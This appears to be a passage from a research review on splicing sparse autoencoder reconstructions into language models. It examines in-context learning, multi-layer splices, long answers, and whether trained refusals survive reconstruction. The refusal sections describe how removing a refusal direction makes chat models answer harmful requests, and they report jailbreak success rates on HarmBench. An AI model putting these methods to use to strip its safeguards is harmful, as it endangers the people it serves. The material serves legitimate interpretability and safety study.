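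Plain dictionary reconstruction preserved task vectors poorly. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reconstructed these vectors, each reconstruction typically used more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructions were noticeably less effective than the originals at inducing it. Choosing the features with a search instead of the encoder didn't solve the problem.

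One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, so it differs from any activation in the dictionary's training data. Vectors that steer a model's behavior seem to cause this problem in general. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) cites an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing seemingly irrelevant features from such a vector sometimes made it work better.

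Kharlapenko and colleagues' solution, which they call task vector cleaning, adjusts the code to suit the task. It starts from the encoder's code θ for the task vector, decodes it, and adds the result at the arrows of 24 prompts without examples. It then changes θ step by step to minimize

loss on the answers + λ‖θ‖₁

where the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. On new word pairs, the cleaned vectors were about as effective as the original task vectors and sometimes more so, with 50% to 80% fewer active features. In Gemma 1 2B this held up to about layer 14.

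The cleaning result shows that the dictionary's directions can be combined into a vector that induces the task. It doesn't show that the encoder would produce that combination in a spliced model, because a splice uses the encoder's code without fitting it to the right answers. A splice could still work where plain reconstruction failed, since its encoder receives real activations rather than an average.

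One comparison in the experiments comes close to answering the question. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried encoding the activations before averaging them and averaging them before encoding, and found that the two orders performed similarly as starting points for the cleaning. Because decoding only adds up features, averaging the codes and then decoding gives the average of the activations' reconstructions. For splicing, it would be most useful to know how well this average reconstruction induces the task before any cleaning. If it did so almost as well as the original task vector, ordinary reconstructions would have to contain most of the task information.

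Kharlapenko and colleagues also traced how the examples lead to the answer. One group of features is active almost only on the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" after "hot →", and indicates which task the prompt has demonstrated. Another group is active mostly at the arrows and prepares the model to carry out the task. Removing features of the first group weakened the second. A splice could therefore damage in-context learning at the examples, even if its reconstruction at the final arrow were perfect. For some tasks, the dictionary had several features for particular words instead of a single feature of the first kind, which they attribute to the limits of their dictionaries.

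In a further test, they ran prompts with examples while removing all but the most important parts of layers 10 to 17. Keeping about 500 parts, mostly features at particular types of token, preserved 60% of the performance on average, where 0% is the performance with every part removed and 100% is that of the full model. They chose the parts for their importance to the task, and these could include error terms, so the 60% doesn't measure how well the model would perform with an ordinary splice.

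### Accuracy by number of examples

To measure in-context learning in a spliced model, a tester would vary the number of examples in the prompt, for instance 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and compare accuracy with and without the splice. Write O(n) for the original model's accuracy with n examples and S(n) for the spliced model's. The share of the benefit from examples that survives is

(S(n) − S(0)) / (O(n) − O(0))

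Suppose sixteen examples raise the original model's accuracy from 20% to 80% and the spliced model's from 15% to 45%. The spliced model keeps half the benefit (30 of 60 percentage points). The scores without examples matter because a spliced model that had only lost some of the answers would also do worse with sixteen examples, even if it learned from them just as well.

Existing scores on prompts with examples don't measure whether a model can still learn from its context when it runs on reconstructions. For instance, Chaudhary and Geiger's prompts about cities included examples, but they left the model's activations on those examples unchanged.

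More examples also make the prompt longer, so the tester should add irrelevant text to the shorter prompts to match the length of the longer ones. Otherwise, a dictionary that fails after 128 tokens would look as if it damaged learning. Splicing in the reconstructions only at the examples in some runs and only at the final question in others would also help locate the damage.

The choice of tasks also matters, because a splice might well spare the ability to recognize a familiar task and damage the ability to learn a new one, or the reverse. A model that sees "hot → cold" may only need to recognize a task it learned in training. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their account of task features assumes in-context learning works this way. A task with arbitrary labels, such as "blue" for animals and "green" for tools, would require the model to learn the rule from the prompt.

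## Do refusals and other trained behaviors survive?

In the most direct test, five of six models gave fewer harmful answers to harmful requests after one dictionary was spliced in, and the sixth gave somewhat more. So models don't seem to refuse far less often with a dictionary in place. But the test can't show whether those five models refused more often or just got worse at answering, and other experiments found that dictionaries trained on web text can represent refusal poorly.

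### Why refusals are at special risk

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests, which makes it a chat model. Refusal comes almost entirely from this second stage, but researchers have built many dictionaries from base models, and even those who used a chat model often ran ordinary documents through it.

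A dictionary trained this way has received few, if any, of the activations that lead to a refusal, so refusal is likely to be one of the rare features that dictionary training captures poorly.

Refusals also depend on few tokens, so damage to them may barely raise the average loss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) cites a finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a splice lowers the probability of the "I" that opens "I can't help with that" from 95% to 5%, that token alone raises the average loss over a 300-token refusal by only 0.01 nats. But when the spliced model writes its own reply, it will usually begin differently and may go on to comply.

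### Dictionaries trained on conversations and on general text

In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones.

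*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether dictionaries capture this direction. The test used two dictionaries trained for the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, with every text wrapped in the model's chat format.

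| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |

The conversation dictionary and the Pile dictionary each did better on their own kind of text. On conversations, they differed by only about one percentage point of loss recovered, but they differed much more on refusal. Kissane and colleagues reconstructed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The direction from the conversation dictionary was considerably closer to the true one. They also tried to rebuild the direction from small numbers of features, and the Pile dictionary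 needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature of the conversation dictionary.

That single feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the reply. The closest match in the Pile dictionary was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions. Splicing in the Pile dictionary might therefore preserve the topic of a request but weaken the signal to refuse it.

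The experiments did not test whether refusals survive reconstruction, because the model never wrote replies with a plain reconstruction in place. The behavioral test removed individual directions from the activations. It shows that the conversation dictionary's feature affects refusal, but not that a model running on the Pile dictionary's reconstructions would stop refusing. The experiments also covered only one very small model, with one dictionary trained on each kind of text.

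### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Other results seem more reassuring. Earlier the same year, Kissane and colleagues spliced dictionaries trained on base models into the corresponding chat models (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*). In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the loss gap was 0.10 nats with the base model's dictionary and 0.08 with one trained on the chat model itself. They found much the same in Qwen1.5 0.5B.

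These figures exclude a few unusually large activations, mostly at the first token and at line breaks. They were less than 1% of all activations, but the transferred dictionaries reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread to other positions. A little more training fixed the problem. After another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the base dictionary for Mistral was about as good, large activations included, as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

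Lieberum and colleagues similarly found that, on 1,024 replies written by the Gemma-2-9B chat model, dictionaries from the base model increased the loss only slightly more than dictionaries from the chat model did.

A dictionary can transfer well in this sense and still make both models much worse at predicting text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a loss gap of 0.863 nats for a dictionary in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 in the chat version, and treats this as successful transfer. The gaps are close, but they mean the probability of the correct token fell by 58% in the base model and 59% in the chat model.

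Transfer also depends on how much the further training changed the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) tested Mistral-7B after further training on mathematics and the first-generation Gemma 2B after further training on Python code.

| Model | Similarity of activations to the base model's | Loss gap in the base model (nats) | Loss gap after further training (nats) |
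|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B, Python code | 0.669 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

The similarity is the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same tokens, where 1 means the same direction. The Gemma model, with a gap of 4.21 nats, was almost useless. Its developer had started from the chat version of Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues had already found that dictionaries didn't transfer to that version, whose weights are unusually different from the base model's. Measuring the similarity is a quick first check before using someone else's dictionary, although two models are too few to establish a threshold. Kutsyk and colleagues ran both tests on the dictionaries' original training text, not mathematics or code, so the good result for Mistral doesn't show that the model could still solve mathematical problems.

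### Why a dictionary can transfer and still miss refusals

The results on transfer and on refusal are compatible because the transfer tests compared dictionaries trained on similar text. In the Mistral test, the base model's and chat model's dictionaries were both trained on the Pile. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat-model dictionaries on ordinary pretraining documents in a chat format. Two dictionaries with equal loss gaps may both lack features for refusal.

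Kissane and colleagues varied both the model and the text used to train dictionaries, and found that the text mattered more. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also found that text had the larger effect across six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance of base-model dictionaries by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added 2 to 3 more. The increases were very small for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

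A second reason is that a feature can matter for behavior but have little effect on average loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries looked worse when judged by unexplained variance than by loss. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, but also adds some new features with little effect on next-token prediction. A dictionary without the new features would reconstruct activations less accurately, but the loss would barely rise. The Mistral figures fit this idea. The base model's dictionary explained 61% of the variance and the chat model's explained 69%, but their loss gaps differed by only 0.02 nats.

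Galichin and colleagues tested how well a dictionary trained on a base model can represent refusal. They trained the dictionary on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using web text, then applied it to the chat version and picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. The best combination of these features had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, accounting for only about a quarter of its squared length. Yet removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself did. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests tested.

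A dictionary trained without conversations can therefore contain much of what controls refusal. The result is better than the one Kissane and colleagues got with the Pile, perhaps because this dictionary was twice as large and was trained on five times as many tokens. The experiment didn't test splicing, however, because Galichin and colleagues fitted the features' weights to the refusal direction instead of using the encoder's code.

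McDougall and colleagues made newer dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking the base models' dictionaries and training them further on the chat models' own replies to user prompts, many of which came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Comparing the chat models' refusal rates when they run on these dictionaries and on the base models' dictionaries would measure how much the extra training helps preserve refusals.

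### Harmful requests with a dictionary in place

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) had spliced models reply to harmful requests. They spliced one dictionary into an intermediate layer of each of six models and gave the models about 218 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The models received each request in a plain version and in adversarial versions designed to get past refusals.

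The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer. In the adversarial columns, each model, original or spliced, was tested on prompts prepared against it.

| Model | Plain, original | Plain, spliced | Adversarial, original | Adversarial, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
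| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 |

On adversarial prompts, every spliced model gave fewer harmful answers. Saiyed and colleagues report that the median rate of harmful answers fell from 55% to 19%, though the medians calculated from the table are 53% and 20%. On plain requests, the rate rose in Llama-3.1 8B and fell in Gemma-2 2B, but both changes are less than two standard errors, so chance could explain either. The rate clearly fell in the other four models.

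Saiyed and colleagues also varied the layer. Splicing at layer 5 of Gemma-2 9B lowered the share of harmful answers to plain requests from 29.6% to 12.2%, while splicing at layer 27 of Llama-3.1 8B raised it by 5 points, to 23.9%. The paper describes both early splices in Gemma and late ones in Llama as raising the share, but Gemma's 12.2% is high only compared with the 1.8% for the splice at layer 19.

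Late splices may be riskier for refusals than early ones. *When Safety Speaks a Language* searched every layer of three chat models, in eight languages, for features that predict whether the model will answer harmfully. These features were nearly absent in early layers and mostly strongest in the last third. A late splice therefore replaces the refusal signal itself, while an early one replaces only the information the model later uses to compute it. One small rise in one Llama model weakly supports this.

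Saiyed and colleagues don't state whether they used the base or chat versions of Gemma 2, so it's also unclear how many of the six models had learned to refuse. The Gemma 2 dictionaries came from the base versions. A base model has had no safety training, so a change in how many harmful answers it gives can't show whether trained refusals survive. The two Llama dictionaries came from chat models. After the splice, the larger of these models gave about half as many harmful answers to plain requests, and the smaller gave somewhat more.

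### Why spliced models gave fewer harmful answers

Saiyed and colleagues think the dictionary acts as a bottleneck. A reconstruction can contain only a few features at a time, so it may drop the unusual patterns that adversarial prompts depend on. As evidence, they show that sparser dictionaries protected Gemma-2 9B better. On prompts prepared against the original model, the spliced model gave harmful answers 0.9% of the time with 11 active features, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310, compared with 77.3% for the original model.

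But sparser dictionaries also reconstruct activations less accurately, so this trend would also appear if the splice only made the model less capable. A model that misunderstands a request or loses track of what it is saying can't give a useful harmful answer. A bottleneck for adversarial patterns also doesn't explain the fall on plain requests, which contain no such patterns.

Saiyed and colleagues did not test general ability, so their results don't show how much of it the models had lost. O'Brien and colleagues, whose Phi-3 Mini results appeared earlier, measured general ability but not refusals for their unsteered splice.

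However, lost ability can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-2 9B. With the splice in place, it gave harmful answers to 1.8% of the plain requests but 38.1% of the adversarial prompts prepared against it. The original model gave harmful answers to 31.2% of those same adversarial prompts. The spliced model could still write harmful answers but, for some reason, mostly did not when asked plainly. *When Safety Speaks a Language* gives further evidence that a splice needn't ruin a model's writing. In one experiment on the chat version of Gemma-2 9B, a reconstruction with five features removed replaced the activation at layer 39 for the first 100 tokens of each reply, and 95% of the replies were still fully fluent. The figures for Llama and Qwen models were lower, at 76% and 79%, perhaps partly because of the removed features.

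The results also depend on the choice of judge. Saiyed and colleagues used three automatic judges to score replies to a further 1,500 adversarial prompts from other collections. One looks for typical refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a failure to refuse. The other two, the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard, are models trained to recognize harmful replies.

| Judge | Original models: failures | Spliced models: failures |
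|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 44.8% | 41.4% |

The 95% intervals overlap for all three judges, so none of these changes is certain. The HarmBench classifier flagged fewer replies as harmful after the splice, but the share of replies with a refusal phrase did not rise and may have fallen, from 4.0% to 3.1%. If both judges are right, the spliced models gave more answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, such as vague, wrong or off-topic ones. But the phrase list may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

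A simple control would help distinguish a bottleneck from general damage. The tester would replace the dictionary's error with random noise, scaled to cause the same loss gap on ordinary conversations. If the noisy model gave as few harmful answers as the model running on reconstructions, the protection would come from general damage rather than the dictionary's features.

### Refusals of harmless requests

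A splice could also make a model refuse too much. If the reconstruction regularly adds a component along the refusal direction, it has the same effect as steering the model towards refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined several kinds of refusal that had different directions in the activations. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, and stronger steering made the models refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones.

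A fall in harmful answers may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. Saiyed and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their results can't rule this out, although the phrase counts make it unlikely for the 1,500 additional prompts. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, would be the most sensitive test.

### Admitting ignorance

Models also learn to decline questions they can't answer, which is closer to honesty than to safety. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, 784 factual questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and usually began those replies with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

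Kazei then encoded the activations at the end of the questions with a dictionary trained on the base model. The reconstructions explained only half the variance, but one feature was active before every one of the 147 refusals. It was also active before 49% of the wrong answers, so it can't distinguish refusals from wrong answers by itself. Adding its direction to the activations before 30 wrong answers made a typical refusal opening the most likely next token in all 30 cases. So a poor reconstruction can still contain a usable signal for a trained behavior.

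With strong steering along a related direction, every reply to these questions began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Counting opening phrases would therefore have greatly overestimated how often the model declined. The same mistake is possible with a spliced model, so the judge needs to read the whole reply.

Kazei found no comparable feature for confidently making up an answer, which seems to be this model's default when it lacks a fact. If so, losing the refusal feature in a splice would turn admissions of ignorance into invented answers. When Kazei steered the model strongly away from refusing, it gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had originally declined.

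Other trained behaviors, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and a consistent persona, may depend less on how a reply begins because they can affect the wording of the entire reply. Galichin and colleagues cite a finding that features for a "misaligned persona" already exist in base models and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens them. A base-model dictionary could therefore contain features for a persona, but that wouldn't show that a spliced model keeps its persona.

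### Preference judgments in reward models

Reward models, the answer-scoring models from the compression tests, also learn from human preferences. Developers use their scores to train chat models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in reward models built on the base and chat versions.

Reconstructions from base-model dictionaries in layers 0 to 9, with no features edited, changed the reward score by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. Beyond layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the changes in score became erratic. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' further training, which probably changed the later layers more than the early ones.

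These averages don't show how many preferences changed, because a preference depends on the difference between two answers' scores. If a splice lowers both scores by 1, the preference stays the same, but if it lowers the higher score by 1.1 and raises the lower one by 1.1, it reverses a 2-point lead.

Sun and colleagues' main experiment provides indirect evidence that preferences survive. They removed formatting features to stop the reward models from favoring answers with headings and bullet points, then ran the later layers on the edited reconstructions without restoring the error term. Accuracy rose an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to better-looking wrong ones, and overall performance held steady. The early-layer reconstructions must have preserved most of what the models needed to judge answers. But the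 gain from removing the formatting features may have hidden some damage from using reconstructions, and only the accuracy with unedited reconstructions would show how much.

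## What happens when the splice covers more tokens, more layers or a long answer?

The damage grows, sometimes abruptly. A vision-language model answered questions about images almost as well as before when the splice covered only the image tokens, but scored near chance when it covered the text tokens too. Llama-3.1-8B could still predict text fairly well with three dictionaries in place, but hardly at all with five. Long answers may also get worse because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, but there is very little direct evidence of how much.

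### Image tokens and text tokens

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. An image encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes like word embeddings. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual stream of one such model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. They used 1.2 million captioned images and mixed image tokens with text tokens. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, of which 5 on average were active per token.

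They then spliced in one dictionary at a time and tested the model on three sets of questions about images. MMMU covers many college subjects, MMMU-Pro is a harder version of it, and A-OKVQA has questions about everyday pictures that require general knowledge. Accuracy fell slightly when they used reconstructions only at the image tokens, but it fell almost to chance when they used them at all tokens, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

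Loss recovered would not have predicted this failure. Rajaram and colleagues measured loss recovered on held-out captions and found it fairly competitive with published results for text-only models.

They think the likely cause is that the dictionaries learned mainly from captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks ask complex multiple-choice questions. This would also explain the good loss scores, which were also measured on captions. But the dictionaries were also extremely sparse, with only five active features per token. The Gemma 2 models that kept most of their benchmark accuracy with a dictionary in place probably had around 70. Five features may be enough for a small patch of an image, which has many similar neighbors, but not for a word in an exam question. Training one equally sparse dictionary on exam questions and another with 50 active features on captions would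 help separate the two explanations.

The good result for image tokens may also be less impressive than it looks. In another experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time, and had a judge model rate the coherence of the image descriptions. This ruined the descriptions in the early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. By then the model has apparently moved most of the information it uses from the image tokens to the text tokens. Three of the five dictionaries were at later layers, where even zeros might have reduced accuracy only slightly. This isn't certain, because a coherent description can still be wrong, but the experiment suggests that layer 8 is the most demanding test.

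Image classifiers behave similarly. Many are transformers that divide an image into patches, represent each patch with a token, and add a summary token used to classify the image. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the outputs of their MLP layers with sparse reconstructions. On one set of images, a classifier's accuracy stayed between 61% and 62% when only the summary token's outputs were replaced, even at every layer. It fell from 61.7% to 51.1% when the patch tokens' outputs were replaced instead. Replacing outputs in only the last few layers did almost no harm, whichever tokens were included.

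In the formula for an answer's margin, each spliced position shifts the margin by its own g · e, which may explain why splicing more tokens usually does more damage. If these shifts are random and about equally large, their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of positions, so 100 positions shift the margin about ten times as much as one. If they all have the same sign, 100 positions shift it about 100 times as much.

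### Several dictionaries at once

Chen and colleagues spliced up to 15 dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The dictionaries came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had 131,072 features each, with 50 active per token. The last column of the table gives the loss after the team trained small additions to the model's weights with all the dictionaries in place.

| Dictionaries | Layers | Loss (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
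|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 7.4% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.9% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.94 |
| 7 | every fourth, 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 1 in 2,500 | 2.78 |
| 10 | every third, 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 1 in 20,000 | 3.36 |
| 15 | every second, 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 1 in 60,000 | 5.78 |

With three dictionaries, the loss falls between the losses Delisle and Tan measured for the original Pythia-1.4B (3.19) and GPT-2 (3.96). Models like these write mostly grammatical sentences and know some common facts, but score close to chance on exams like MMLU. The comparison is loose because the test texts and tokenizers differ, and a spliced model may not lack the same abilities as a small one.

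With five or more dictionaries, the model is probably useless for most purposes. Chen and colleagues note that a loss of almost 10 nats is worse than a unigram model's, which ignores the context and predicts each token by how common it is. Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats, not much worse than the loss with 15 dictionaries.

Even so, a very high loss doesn't prove that every ability is gone. A model would have a loss of 9.7 nats if it predicted 30% of tokens correctly with certainty and gave the correct token a one-in-a-million probability on the rest. Testing these spliced models on a few easy tasks would show whether they keep some abilities despite the high loss.

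The damage depends on more than the number of dictionaries, since five did more damage than seven. The three sets with losses near 10 or above all include layers 6, 18 and 30, and the seven-layer set includes none of them. Layer 30 is also in the three-layer set, so it can't explain the jump by itself, but a single poor dictionary at layer 6 or 18 might. Splicing in each dictionary alone would be a simple check to do before combining several.

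The adapted model had a lower loss with three dictionaries than the original model had with one. But adaptation changed the model's weights, so these scores don't show what the original can do with reconstructions.

The damage occurs partly because each dictionary after the first receives activations unlike those it was trained on. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) spliced ordinary dictionaries into four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, and the loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37 nats. They then trained new dictionaries for the later layers on only the part of each activation that a linear formula could not predict from the previous spliced layer. When the model runs, they apply the formula to the previous reconstruction and subtract the result from the current activation before encoding it. This removes an earlier error from the next dictionary's input if the error has carried forward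 in a predictable way.

The new dictionaries roughly halved the damage, to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats, although they explained less of the variance. Even a gap of 0.74 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about half.

Poduval and colleagues also ran a gentler test, in which every dictionary received activations from an unmodified run of the model. The new dictionaries raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. But each splice overwrites the earlier ones' changes to the residual stream, so the layers after the last splice receive only the final reconstruction. The small increase in loss therefore doesn't show that the dictionaries work well together.

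The damage from several splices can also be less than the sum of their separate effects. Poduval and colleagues found this with ordinary dictionaries at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, especially when few features were active. A possible reason is that the dictionaries lose much of the same information, so later splices remove less that is new.

### Replacement models

Researchers who want to trace a whole computation need to replace part of every layer. They often use transcoders, dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder replaces only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so the sum from earlier layers still passes through.

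In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. They left the attention layers unchanged and called the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model at Anthropic, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

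Ameisen and colleagues limited these prompts to ones where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out uninteresting tokens. The replacement model therefore got half the tokens wrong in a sample that excluded the easiest ones. Agreement on ordinary text could well be higher, because many of its tokens are easy to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives about 50% as the figure for full replacement.

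A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record the error term at every layer and token, and add these terms back as constants. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the scaling factors that normalize the model's activations. The result reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because the direct effect of one feature on another is now linear, they can calculate how much each feature contributed.

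The exact match holds by construction, but only for that prompt. In one example with the cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The rest came from error terms, whose origin the method can't explain. For one prompt that used scrambled spelling to request malware, almost everything in the graph at the prompt's tokens was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

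The local replacement model can also respond differently from the original model when a researcher makes the same change to both. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Transcoders that train together can learn to compensate for each other's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by replacing all four MLP layers of their small model with transcoders. Separately trained transcoders raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when used one at a time and by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when used together, which is about the sum of the separate increases or somewhat more. Transcoders trained together, on activations already altered by the earlier ones, raised the loss by as little as 0.32 nats. But the same transcoders raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when they received unaltered activations, because they had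 learned to correct for the earlier transcoders' usual errors.

The reverse mismatch was worse. Transcoders trained together on unaltered activations added about 0.2 nats when tested on unaltered activations, but 2.9 to 3.5 nats when errors could pass from layer to layer. Tests of how a full replacement model performs therefore have to let errors propagate.

Reconstruction error can again be a poor guide to how much the output changes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a simpler MLP replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and adjusts their combined output with a trained matrix. In Gemma 3 4B, it had much higher reconstruction error than transcoders but lower output KL, and they found the same pattern in other models. This may be partly because they trained the matrix in part to reduce output KL, which gives it an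 advantage over any transcoder trained only to reproduce MLP outputs.

### Errors in a long answer

Scoring a spliced model on a given text doesn't show how errors accumulate, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose the original and spliced models always pick the likeliest token, and their choices agree at 98% of positions in a given text. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that both models write the same 100-token answer is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

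| Choices changed on given text | Chance that 100 tokens stay identical | Chance that 1,000 tokens stay identical |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost zero |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Real changes probably cluster in difficult passages instead of occurring independently. If they all fell in one answer out of five and affected 10% of its tokens, the average would still be 2%, but the other four answers would stay identical. The calculation also applies only up to the first difference, because after that the two models have different inputs and the rate on the given text no longer describes how often they disagree.

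Many of the changes will be harmless. A splice most easily changes the next token when the top two options have similar probabilities, and in ordinary writing these options are often interchangeable, such as "big" and "large" or a comma and a dash. Two answers can share few words after the first difference and still mean the same thing, so requiring identical text is too strict for most purposes.

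A few changes in a chain of reasoning can matter much more, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the splice adds a 5% chance of a mistake at each step. If every mistake ruins the answer, only 36% of the solutions that would have been right stay right. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, 60% do. A splice could also damage the model's ability to check and correct its own work, so that ability is worth testing separately.

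Mistakes may also become more frequent as the answer gets longer. Once a spliced model has written something odd, its activations may differ more from those in the dictionary's training data. The next reconstructions would then be worse, making further mistakes more likely. Measuring the loss gap on well-written text can't show whether this happens.

### Tests on generated output

The best evidence that generation can survive a splice comes from outside ordinary language. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied a transformer that writes molecules as strings of symbols. With reconstructions spliced into the residual stream, more than 97% of the generated strings described chemically valid molecules at every layer and dictionary size tested. The model must therefore have kept the rules for opening and closing brackets and rings. But validity is like correct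 grammar, and it doesn't show that the model could still produce a molecule with a particular property.

Errors can also accumulate in image generators, which refine a picture over several passes. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders, left out the error terms, and compared complete images for 512 prompts with the original model's. It compared complete images because small errors can add up over the layers and the four passes, so good scores for each layer don't guarantee a good picture. The same reasoning applies to written answers.

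For language models, there is little evidence on long solutions. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that Phi-3 Mini did no worse on GSM8K with one dictionary in place, so a splice doesn't always ruin a worked solution. But GSM8K contains school problems with short solutions, and the dictionary had been trained on text in the model's own chat format. There appears to be no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model running on plain reconstructions writes its own solutions to mathematics, programming or other reasoning problems.

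Recent work on reasoning uses dictionaries to edit features rather than to test reconstructions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests the effect of strengthening particular features while models write long solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) also edits features, and it keeps the error term in place so that the dictionary itself does not degrade the model.

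The dictionaries from *From Outcome to Representation* would suit the missing test well. They were built for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on long solutions in mathematics, science and code written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A tester would only need to leave out the error term and let the models solve problems. AIME 2024 alone would be too small, because with 30 problems the standard error of an accuracy score can reach 9 percentage points.

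The problems should also vary in solution length. If the spliced model solves problems with short solutions but fails those with long ones, accumulated error is a likely cause, provided the original model solves both kinds about equally often. Splicing only at the prompt's tokens in some runs and only at the answer's tokens in others would show whether the failures come from processing the problem or from working out the solution.

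## Is a lost ability absent from the reconstruction, or only unreadable to the later layers?

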